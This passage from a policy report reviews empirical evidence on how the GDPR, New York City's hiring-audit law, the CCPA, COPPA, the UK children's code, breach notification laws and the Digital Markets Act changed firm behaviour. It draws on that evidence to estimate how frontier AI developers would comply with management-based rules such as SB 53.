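EU companies acted as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive, but their total variable costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, because data is a small part of what most companies spend. Paperwork and legal advice may have cost companies more than the data they gave up. The paper cites surveys in which companies reported compliance costs of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. It doesn't estimate the value of the privacy gained.

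The study excludes multinationals, the companies most like frontier AI developers, and it found that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger companies. It also measures how much data companies kept but not whether they handled that data lawfully.

### Trackers on websites

Websites reacted quickly to the GDPR and then mostly went back to what they had been doing. Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. They counted each site's vendors, the outside companies that supply services like advertising, visitor statistics and video. One week after the GDPR's deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so few sites had made these changes early. By December the average had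 risen to 14.9.

The number of vendors might have grown without the law, so a return to the old level doesn't prove that the effect had disappeared. If the number had grown 6% a year, it would have risen from 14.5 in May to about 15 by December. The actual figure was 14.9, so little of the overall effect can have survived. Some of the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most. Their number fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% below the old level in December.

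Peukert and colleagues found the same pattern in the total number of outside domains, which dropped and then resumed growing at the old rate. The number that set cookies stayed lower for sites the GDPR covered, although browser changes in the autumn make the last months hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues, the main dissenters, found that EU sites were still using fewer trackers than expected through the end of 2019, particularly trackers that collect and share personal data. But unlike Johnson and colleagues, they found little effect on advertising trackers. The results differ partly because Miller and colleagues compare EU sites with fast-growing non-EU sites, while Johnson and colleagues compare them with their own past. Zhuo and colleagues found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem, because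 trackers contribute little to the traffic on those networks.

Johnson and colleagues tested several explanations for the rebound in vendor use and could account for only a small part of it. Sites that adopted consent tools used more vendors afterward, but this explains less than 2% of the rebound. Ordinary growth explains perhaps a fifth. Only a third of the connections that sites cut in the first week were back by December, so most of the increase came from sites taking on vendors they hadn't used before.

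They suggest that sites stopped expecting punishment. EU regulators issued no fines over these practices until the end of 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Vendor use fell again around the advertising industry's revision of its consent standard in autumn 2020 and the French regulator's compliance deadline in spring 2021, both of which made enforcement look more likely. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the research on inspections and fines, where much of the effect came from the regulator's reputation.

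These violations were easy to detect. Anyone can record which outside companies a web page contacts, and regulators in France and Ireland did so. The chance of detection was high, but the chance of a sanction after detection was close to zero for two and a half years, which kept the expected penalty low. Analysts should therefore be careful about assuming that developers will obey a rule just because breaches are easy to detect.

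The rebound also affects how long a period an estimate should cover. Suppose an effect begins at 15% and fades evenly to zero over six months. It averages 7.5% over those six months and 3.75% over the first year. Someone who measured it in the first week and assumed it would last would overstate the first year's average effect about fourfold.

### Tracking in mobile apps

Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, examined the code of nearly two million Android apps from the UK version of Google's app store, about half from 2017 and half from early 2020, when EU law still applied in the UK. Very little had changed:

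| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps containing at least one tracker | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Median number of tracking companies per app | 5 | 5 |
| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |

The study has no control group, and Kollnig and colleagues say it can't establish what the GDPR caused. Tracking might have grown a lot without the law. The method also finds trackers in an app's code but doesn't show whether they run. Even so, a law that most app developers were obeying would probably have produced some detectable change across two million apps.

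Other evidence suggests that companies weren't obeying the GDPR. *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) ran about 1,200 Android apps and found that most didn't ask for consent to tracking at all. In one group of apps that did ask, the average app contacted 5.2 tracking servers before the user made a choice and 7.5 after the user opted out, so the consent screen didn't protect users from tracking.

Part of the reason may be that many app developers don't control the tracking. They add ready-made software from companies such as Google and Facebook and usually can't see its source code. The GDPR puts duties on the app developer because it decides to use the data, but puts no direct duties on the people who write the software it adds. It helps to check whether the company that owes a duty under an AI rule can change the conduct.

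### Consent notices

The GDPR's most visible effect was the spread of consent notices on European websites. Degeling and colleagues, whose results Nouwens and colleagues summarize, estimated that 62.1% of websites in Europe displayed one after the deadline, 16 percentage points more than shortly before. They also found that 72.6% of sites updated privacy policies they already had. An advertising technology company that used a narrower definition found notices on only 20.4% of sites, so the share of sites with notices is uncertain, but nobody seems to dispute that it rose.

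Most of the consent notices didn't do what the law requires. Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of the five most common consent tools from 680 of the 10,000 most popular UK websites. Under EU law, consent must be a free and positive act, so neither a pre-ticked box nor continued browsing counts. Regulators also hold that refusing should be as easy as accepting. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites met the minimum requirements that Nouwens and colleagues drew from these rules.

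The design of a consent notice strongly affects what people choose. In a small experiment with 40 participants, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Utz and colleagues found a stronger effect. Only 0.16% of visitors accepted tracking when they had to tick the options themselves, compared with 83.55% when the site had ticked them in advance. Site owners therefore had a strong reason to display a notice, and an equally strong one to design it to steer visitors toward consent.

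Studies of particular groups of sites had similar results. In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues examined the notices of 300 news outlets by hand and found that 297 used designs that steer or mislead visitors, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Matte and colleagues found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites reported a visitor's consent to advertisers before the visitor had chosen anything.

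By a rough calculation, few of the new notices gave users a real choice. If 16 in every 100 sites added a notice because of the GDPR, and 11.8% of those notices met the minimum standard, about two sites in 100 gained a valid one. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two studies used different samples, and it leaves out sites that improved a notice they already had. An analyst who counted all the new notices would have reported an effect about eight times as large.

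The low figure describes notices from 2019. Regulators have since fined several companies over them, so it isn't a good estimate of how many notices comply today.

### Fewer apps and more concentrated markets

Some companies responded to the GDPR by leaving the market or not entering it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the missing apps weren't all low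 quality.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, and therefore probably overestimated the exits. Apps also disappear for other reasons. Only 33.9% of the apps in Kollnig and colleagues' 2017 sample were still in the store in early 2020. Because that period includes the GDPR's start, the figure doesn't show how many apps would have left without it, but it does show that losing a third of apps over a couple of years isn't unusual. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, though it depends on the same before-and-after comparison. It is plausible that the GDPR increased exits and reduced new apps, but the estimated sizes of these effects are best treated as upper limits.

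When an app leaves the market, its developer stops collecting data, so strictly speaking the law has changed the developer's conduct. Analysts should still keep exits separate from compliance. A frontier developer that withheld a model from Europe would also stop breaching EU rules, but Europeans would lose the model and the developer might not change its testing.

The GDPR also increased concentration among web technology vendors, at least for a while. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, which gives large shares extra weight. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 17% in the first week, and by 25% among advertising vendors. Sites were dropping small vendors and keeping large ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's kept only one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors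 other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

After the GDPR took effect, the share of sites using Google Analytics, Google's visitor-statistics service, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, but its competitors lost relatively more, so the market became more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues found the same thing with different data. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent tools, which is evidence against the theory that it rose because visitors more readily gave consent to companies they had heard of. Site owners themselves seem to have favored large vendors. A site can be liable for what its vendors do with data, and a large vendor probably looked like the safer choice.

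By December, overall concentration was back to its old level. Of the four largest vendor categories, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by 6%. Some much smaller categories, such as website security, were also still more concentrated. Kollnig and colleagues found almost no change in concentration between 2017 and 2020 among the companies that track people in mobile apps. Sites caused this side effect by cutting vendors, and it mostly faded as they went back to using more. If they had kept their vendor lists short, the market would probably have stayed more concentrated.

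### Whether stricter regulators got more change

National authorities enforce the GDPR, so differences in their strictness should in principle show how much enforcement matters. Johnson and colleagues ranked countries using a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 organizations how strict their regulator was compared with others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. Sites with visitors mainly from stricter countries cut fewer vendors in the first week and added fewer back by December. Both differences were modest, and neither was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other site characteristics, such as popularity and number of ads.

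Johnson and colleagues offer one explanation for the pattern. Vendor use was lower in weeks when people searched for the GDPR more, and this link was weaker in countries with strict regulators. Perhaps sites expect a lenient regulator to act only when the public is paying attention, and a strict one to act steadily. They also cite studies in which the strictness of regulators affected investment in technology companies and recorded web traffic, so strictness probably matters somewhat. But a ten-year-old opinion survey is a poor measure of what sites expected in 2018, and nobody had yet seen any of these regulators use their new powers. Repeating the comparison with data from after the first large fines would be much more informative.

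### Two forecasts from 2017

The table compares what researchers found with two hypothetical forecasts from 2017, one assuming that every company would comply with the GDPR and the other that none would.

| Conduct | Forecast with full compliance | Forecast with no compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored by companies | Lower, by however much was unnecessary | No change | 26% lower after two years |
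| Vendors setting cookies without consent | Down from 7.3 per site to almost none | No change | Down by at most 2.1 after a week, with little of the overall drop left by December |
| Consent notices | A real choice on nearly every site that tracks people | No new notices | Many new notices, few of them valid |
| Trackers in mobile apps | A sharp fall, or a request for consent | No change | No visible change |
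| New apps | Some loss | No loss | A large fall of disputed size |

We can estimate U directly from the second row. Before the deadline, the average site in Johnson and colleagues' sample had 7.3 vendors that set a cookie on a visitor who hadn't consented. Full compliance would have removed almost all of these, except any the site strictly needed to provide its service. In the first week, sites dropped an average of 2.1 vendors of all kinds. Even if every one of those had set a cookie, sites closed at most 29% of the gap to full compliance, and by December they had closed very little of it. An analyst who assumed no compliance would have been much closer than one who assumed full compliance.

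That analyst would have been badly wrong about stored data, however, and would have missed the changes outside the EU. A compromise forecast of 50% compliance for everything would have been far too high for trackers and valid notices, and wouldn't have covered how much data companies would delete. Neither analyst would have predicted the rise in concentration, because it depends on how companies comply as well as on how many do.

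People could have made better forecasts with what they knew in 2017. A look at a few dozen websites would have shown that many were ignoring the cookie rule of 2009, which made similar demands of the same companies. The commercial incentives were just as clear. Advertising prices fall by about half without cookies to identify visitors, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, so sites that lived on advertising had a strong reason to keep their trackers until a regulator forced them to stop. For most other companies, keeping less data cost a fraction of 1% of their total costs. An analyst who had estimated what each duty would cost companies would probably have ranked these effects correctly, even if the estimated sizes were wrong.

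The timing was harder to predict. Websites made changes when they were most uncertain about what regulators would do, then relaxed as months passed without a fine. What developers do in the first months after a frontier AI law's deadline is therefore poor evidence of a lasting effect. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so developers there may still be in the uncertain period.

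The sizes of the GDPR effects shouldn't carry over directly to frontier developers, because most of these studies give a small website or app the same weight as a large one. Big vendors such as Google and Facebook resemble frontier developers most, but researchers can see from outside only how many sites use them. None of these studies measures what those vendors did with the data they obtained, which is what the GDPR mainly regulates.

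## What other technology rules changed

The GDPR is so broad and famous that it may not be typical. Six other technology rules have left usable evidence about their effects. They range from a New York City ordinance that produced a few dozen documents to an EU law that changed how Google Search works.

### New York City's hiring audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, they have had to pay an independent auditor each year to check the software for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. From 2028, Illinois will likewise require frontier developers to hire their own auditors and publish the findings.

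A few months later, for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

That isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered. The law applies only if the software's output outweighs every other criterion, overrules a human's conclusion, or is the only thing the employer considers. Two employers can use the same product and only one will owe an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The compliance rate would be 10% if half of the 267 used covered software and 52% if a tenth did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," because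 a missing report may mean either that the employer broke the law or that it owed nothing.

The law led roughly 5% of the employers in this sample to publish such an audit, since hardly any would have done so without it. An analyst can estimate this effect without knowing how the 5% divides between coverage (C) and induced compliance (U). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found reports from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies as of November 2024, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often ranks or filters candidates automatically.

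Employers also had a reason not to publish. The law doesn't forbid biased software, but a report showing bias could help someone sue under other laws. US regulators generally treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's. Of the 386 ratios between groups' selection rates in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below that line. But in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study based on 16 interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fail this test. Some had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore probably more favorable than the unpublished ones.

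Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and judged its system "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

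Those figures give a rough chance of detection. A phone complaint had about a 25% chance of arriving, and the agency then spotted about one problem in 17, or 6%:

0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015

The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation. Even if someone complained and the agency always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be about $8,000, which may well be less than the price of an audit. Some of the 17 problems may not have been violations, so the true chance of detection could be higher. But the 32 companies had all published something, and an employer that published nothing was even harder to catch.

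Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to look for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff concluded the agency had this power but rarely used it. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but refused to study why it received so few complaints. The refusal is odd because applicants usually can't tell that software rejected them, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

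The same agency can be effective under a different rule. In 2025 it got $38.9 million from Starbucks because the company broke the city's law on predictable work schedules, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Levine Unveils 2026 Edition of the Employer Violations Dashboard* (2026). More than 15,000 workers were owed money, and each could see their own schedule.

The hiring law may also become more effective. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, an increase in money and staff, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. An estimate for 2027 should probably use a higher U than the early evidence implies. C is unlikely to improve, because employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

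### California's opt-out links

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has required businesses that sell personal information to have a homepage link that lets people refuse the sale. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) checked popular websites twice. Among those that admitted selling data, 83.6% had the link in the first check and 85.6% in January 2021, and 79.8% used the exact wording the law required. Almost no site would have used that wording without the law, so the gap (G) was close to 1 and the law caused nearly all of this compliance.

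Sites complied with the CCPA's opt-out link requirement far more often than with the GDPR's rules on consent notices, even though both concern a small piece of a web page. A link is easy to add, the law dictates its text, and anyone can see whether it is there. A site also loses little revenue if few visitors click on it. The default matters a great deal, because a site needs permission before it tracks someone under the GDPR, while under the CCPA it may keep selling a person's data until they object. The high compliance rate is evidence that sites added links, but not that they sold much less data.

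Companies also partly control whether the rule covers them. In the second check, 41.4% of the websites stated that they did not sell personal information, and the researchers suspected that some of the sites that made no statement did sell it. Suppose 100 sites sell data and 60 of them admit it. If 86% of the 60 have the link and none of the others do, the true compliance rate is about 52%. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) lists lawful reasons for having no link, such as not selling data or honoring an automatic signal from the visitor's browser. It also shows a site whose link is in the page's code but hidden from visitors, so a program that searched only the code would have counted it as compliant.

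### Children's privacy on YouTube

In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general that they had collected children's data without parental consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires that consent. Collins points out in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of the settlement's terms went further than COPPA. YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to label videos made for children. From January 2020, it limited personalized ads and features such as notifications and playlists on those videos.

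For labeled videos, U and substance (S) must have been close to 1. One company controlled the software that served the ads, so it could change how it treated every labeled video at once. Most app developers who ignored the GDPR, by contrast, depended on tracking software that someone else had written.

The burden fell largely on the people who made the videos. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with others among 5,066 leading American channels. Creators of children's content made 13% less of it and moved toward other kinds of video. The share of original content fell by 11%, manual captioning by 27% and views by 20%. Views also became more concentrated on the top channels.

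Some of these numbers may be too large, because the change could also affect the comparison channels. If children's channels lost 10% of their views and half of those went to comparison channels with the same total views, the gap between the groups would be 15 percentage points instead of 10.

The labels are the weakest part of this system because channel owners decide whether their own videos are for children, and they earn more from personalized ads if they say no. Disney later paid $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had mislabeled children's videos, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*. The FTC also accepted in 2019 that it could hold YouTube liable only if it proved that the company actually knew a channel was directed at children (Inside Privacy, *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement*).

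### The UK children's code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code sets out how online services that children are likely to use should protect children's data, for example by setting accounts to high privacy by default. It took full effect in September 2021. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes to child safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made between 2017 and 2024, peaking at 42 in 2021. The changes included private accounts by default and limits on advertising aimed at children. *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* (2024), a separate review of what platforms had publicized, attributes nearly 100 changes to the code.

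The count of 128 covers changes linked to several laws and has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure the code's effect. Wood also relied mostly on the companies' own announcements, and only 8 of the 50 businesses he asked for evidence replied. The timing of the changes is more informative. The other years average about 12 changes each, so 2021 had about 30 more than usual. Some of those may not be due to the code, because leaked research on how Instagram affected teenagers caused a scandal that same autumn, but 30 is a much better starting point than 128.

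Phase two of the study, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026), looked at 70 platforms, including AI chatbots. Wood explains in LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* that some major platforms had replaced default protections with tools that users must find and switch on. Platforms can announce each new tool as a change, so a count of changes could go up while children became less protected.

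Wood used to be a deputy commissioner at the regulator that enforces the code, and 5Rights campaigned for it, so they had little reason to report backsliding unless they had found it. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, in Internet Policy Review, says that regulation evidently changes what platforms do, but nobody yet knows whether children are safer.

### Data-breach notification

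All American states now require companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal information. Lawmakers hoped the embarrassment would make companies spend more on security, which these laws don't directly require. Security spending is hard to observe, so researchers have measured identity theft instead.

States adopted data breach notification laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti made this comparison using FTC data, and their 2008 draft reported that the laws reduced identity theft by just 2% on average, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), put the average reduction at 6.1%. The estimate roughly tripled between versions, which is a reason to treat both figures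 only as evidence that the effect was small and probably not zero.

Only a small effect could be expected, because at most about 35% of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches. The measure also doesn't distinguish the behavior of companies from that of consumers, who may freeze their credit after receiving a letter. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) concludes that whether these laws work is still far from settled.

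Averaging across states also hides differences between the laws. Some require companies to notify a regulator as well as consumers, some allow private lawsuits, and some let the company judge whether a breach is likely enough to cause harm that it should be reported. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later study focused on these differences. The laws that let the company judge are the closest in this respect to California's duty to report frontier AI incidents, under which OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported.

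### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on a few very large platforms that the European Commission names as "gatekeepers," which have had to comply since March 2024. Apple began letting iPhone users in the EU install apps from other companies' stores and pick a browser from a list. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

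The largest total penalty came on July 23, 2026, when the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favoring its own services in Search and €430 million for similar restrictions on developers in its Play Store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported that new American tariffs were already expected that day. The Commission was therefore willing to act under some trade pressure even before President Trump's threats over the fine.

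The Commission had opened its investigation in March 2024, so the case took 28 months (Kirkwood, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, 2026). The fine comes to about one day's revenue for Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024. The threat of further payments is more serious. Google had 60 days to comply or risk paying up to 5% of its average daily turnover (PPC Land, *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days*, 2026). At 2024 revenues the maximum would be about $48 million a day, and the payments would exceed the original fine in about three weeks.

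*Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google had already changed its products by then, and that the Commission acknowledged this. Google said it had to remove instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from Search (bne IntelliNews, *EU fines Google €890mn over search self-preferencing, Play Store rules*), and that booking rates had fallen significantly as a result. Google has a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm, but its complaint is still fairly good evidence that the law changed a product people use and left someone worse off. It doesn't show that rival booking sites gained, which was the purpose of the rule.

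C held because the Commission decides who is a gatekeeper, and G was large because the law targeted profitable practices that no platform would have given up voluntarily. The dispute is over S, since the Commission thinks Google's changes fell short and Google thinks they went too far.

The Commission has another procedure for specifying what a gatekeeper must do. In January 2026 it opened two such proceedings, one on sharing Google's search data and one on opening Android to other companies' AI services, and it had decided both by late July (European Commission (2026)). This procedure carries no fines, but it took about six months instead of 28 and left Google much less room to interpret the rule.

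### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six rules by features that an analyst could have known before they took effect. The last column gives the result.

| Rule | Firms | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can sue | Does the firm decide if it is covered? | Maximum penalty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring audits | Thousands | Rarely | City agency | Largely | $1,500 per violation per day | About 5% of sampled employers published |
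| California opt-out links | Thousands | The link, yes; the sale, no | State; individuals only over data breaches | Partly | $7,500 per intentional violation | Most admitted sellers added a link |
| COPPA on YouTube | One platform, many channels | Mostly | FTC and states | The platform, no; channels label their own videos | About $42,000 per violation in 2019 | Personalization limited on labeled videos |
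| UK children's code | Thousands, a few dominant | Default settings, yes; data use, no | Regulator; individuals for damages | Partly | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Many product changes, some later weakened |
| US breach notification | Nearly every firm | Rarely | States; individuals in some | Often | Varies by state | Small fall in identity theft |
| Digital Markets Act | About seven | Mostly | Commission; rivals in national courts | No | 10% of turnover, 20% if repeated | Products changed; benefit disputed |

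Products changed most where a few companies controlled the conduct and someone else decided whether the rule applied to them. This was true of YouTube and the DMA and, more loosely, of the four big platforms under the UK code. The clearest failure was in New York, where thousands of employers decided for themselves whether the rule covered them. California's opt-out link doesn't fit the pattern, because it got a good result even though it applied to thousands of firms and coverage was partly self-declared. It was also the duty that cost the least to comply with of the six, and its text left nothing to interpret.

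The maximum penalty is a poor predictor of whether a rule changed behavior. New York could in theory have fined an employer half a million dollars a year, but almost no employers seemed to care. Visibility doesn't guarantee compliance either, since anyone with a browser could see the website trackers that violated the GDPR.

This is a weak basis for inference. Suppose we count four of the rules as having changed practice and two as not, and suppose that none of the features really matters. A yes-or-no feature that happens to be present in four of the six cases still has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the results perfectly. With five independent features, the chance that at least one does is

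1 − (14/15)^5 = 0.29

There is a nearly 30% chance that at least one of five irrelevant features would look like a perfect predictor. Rules for a few giant firms also tend to have large penalties and thresholds set by law, so six cases can't separate the influence of each feature. Whoever decides that the UK code "worked" already knows what is in the other columns, which could bias the decision.

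### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past rules similar enough to the new one for their results to serve as a starting estimate. The rules should match on what the firm has to do (publish something, change a default, let in an outsider or abandon a profitable practice), what that costs, and who decides whether the rule applies. These similarities matter more than a shared subject. For example, New York's hiring law and a duty to postpone the release of a dangerous model both regulate AI, but the DMA is a better guide to the duty's effect because postponing a release, like complying with the DMA, means giving up revenue.

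Famous rules are a biased sample of any class of rules. Suppose legislatures adopted 40 comparable duties and 20 of them worked. If researchers and journalists, drawn to scandal, studied 15 of the failures and only 5 of the successes, an analyst who read everything published would see a success rate of 25% instead of 50%. The bias can run the other way when sponsors advertise their successes. It is safer to start from a list compiled without regard to results, such as every technology law that one legislature passed in a given five years, and then search for evidence on each. Laws with no evidence should stay on the list, marked as unknown. If most are unknown, the estimate should have a wide range.

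A compliance rate from another rule is a fair stand-in for U only if few firms were already doing what that rule required, as was the case with California's links.

With a starting figure in hand, the analyst adjusts it for the differences. It helps to do this in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), because multiplying odds can never push a probability above 100%. Suppose a new state law requires ten developers to publish a summary of an outside audit. The rates for publishing duties run from perhaps 10% in New York to about 85% in California, so the analyst starts in the middle at 50%, which is odds of 1. The statute fixes who is covered, which was New York's worst failing, so the analyst triples the odds. A bad audit could help someone sue the developer, as it could in New York, so the analyst halves them:

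1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60%. The multipliers are guesses, and varying the first from 1.5 to 6 gives probabilities from 43% to 75%. Having only ten developers is not a reason to raise the odds again. In the six cases, having few firms nearly always went together with coverage that somebody else decided, so tripling the odds already accounts for most of the advantage of having few firms.

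## Telling paper compliance from changed practice

Substance (S), the share of induced compliance that changes real decisions, is the hardest of the four factors to estimate, because outsiders can read a company's safety plan but can rarely see whether the company follows it. This is hardest under management-based rules such as SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, where each developer writes the framework it must follow.

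### Why developers write their own rules

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe three points at which a regulator can intervene in a firm's work. It can tell a factory which equipment to use, limit what comes out of the chimney, or require the factory to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules suit industries where firms differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the results.

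Frontier AI meets the second condition. Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to measure whether developers are staying under a maximum level of harm. Nobody knows enough about which safeguards work to prescribe them for long. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues adds that the companies hold much of the technical expertise.

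The first condition fits less well. About ten developers train similar models by similar methods, so one set of rules for all of them would be much easier to write than one for thousands of different factories.

Planning rules may also raise induced compliance (U), since managers tend to find their own organization's rules more reasonable than the government's. The main weakness of planning rules is that the firm, which knows the most about its risks, also knows which plan will be easiest to follow. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that it is often unclear what good management is, which makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a plan is inadequate.

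In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher presents Anthropic's response to SB 53 as an example of this problem. Anthropic has a detailed voluntary policy, but the separate compliance framework it published in December 2025 is much less detailed and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Midas Project campaigns for tougher rules, and a company with a less detailed framework may still be careful. But on Gallagher's account only the compliance framework is legally binding, so an analyst estimating the law's effect should read that document rather than the voluntary policy.

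### What planning rules have achieved

The best evidence comes from pollution rules. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write goals and procedures for reducing the risk, without telling them what to achieve or how. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these rules with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 in total. The regulated plants cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change production to create less pollution in the first place. Later summaries of the study put the extra reduction at roughly 30% and report that it faded after about six years.

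These findings suggest that S for a planning rule can be well above zero, at least for a while. As with website trackers after the GDPR, the estimate depends on the period it covers. An effect of 30% for six years and nothing afterward averages 18% over ten. The effect may have faded because planning uncovers cheap improvements that a plant had overlooked, each of which it can make only once. Frontier developers train new models all the time, so their plans may keep turning up new problems, but these developers are also less likely than a small factory to have overlooked a cheap fix.

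The plants reported their own releases, so some of the measured improvement could be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to work reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

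### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for offices, policies and training that make an organization appear to follow the law without affecting its decisions. The idea comes mostly from Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that the statutes banned discrimination but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers came up with their own measures, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure, and copied one another until those measures looked like what the law required.

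In a 2011 paper, Edelman and four colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges had increasingly accepted the existence of formal structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, as evidence that an employer didn't discriminate. Judges deferred most when they had to rule on things they couldn't observe directly. A court judging how well a developer had managed a catastrophic risk would be in the same position, and might easily give too much weight to a well-written framework.

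Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that companies were meeting privacy law with policies, impact assessments and records that did little to protect users. Compliance staff and vendors of compliance software had taken over much of the work of interpreting the law, and they could reduce it to a checklist. The consent notices that spread across European websites after the GDPR fit his description well, since few offered a real choice.

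Internal structures sometimes change what an organization does. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using records from 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did the least to increase the number of women and Black Americans in management. Making particular people responsible for the result, through a committee or full-time staff, did the most.

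### Four questions to ask about a draft rule

An analyst can look for warning signs of paper compliance before a rule takes effect by asking four questions:

1. Does the rule name a decision that must change?
2. Can an outsider see a breach?
3. Can the firm edit the standard?
4. Does a named person answer for it?

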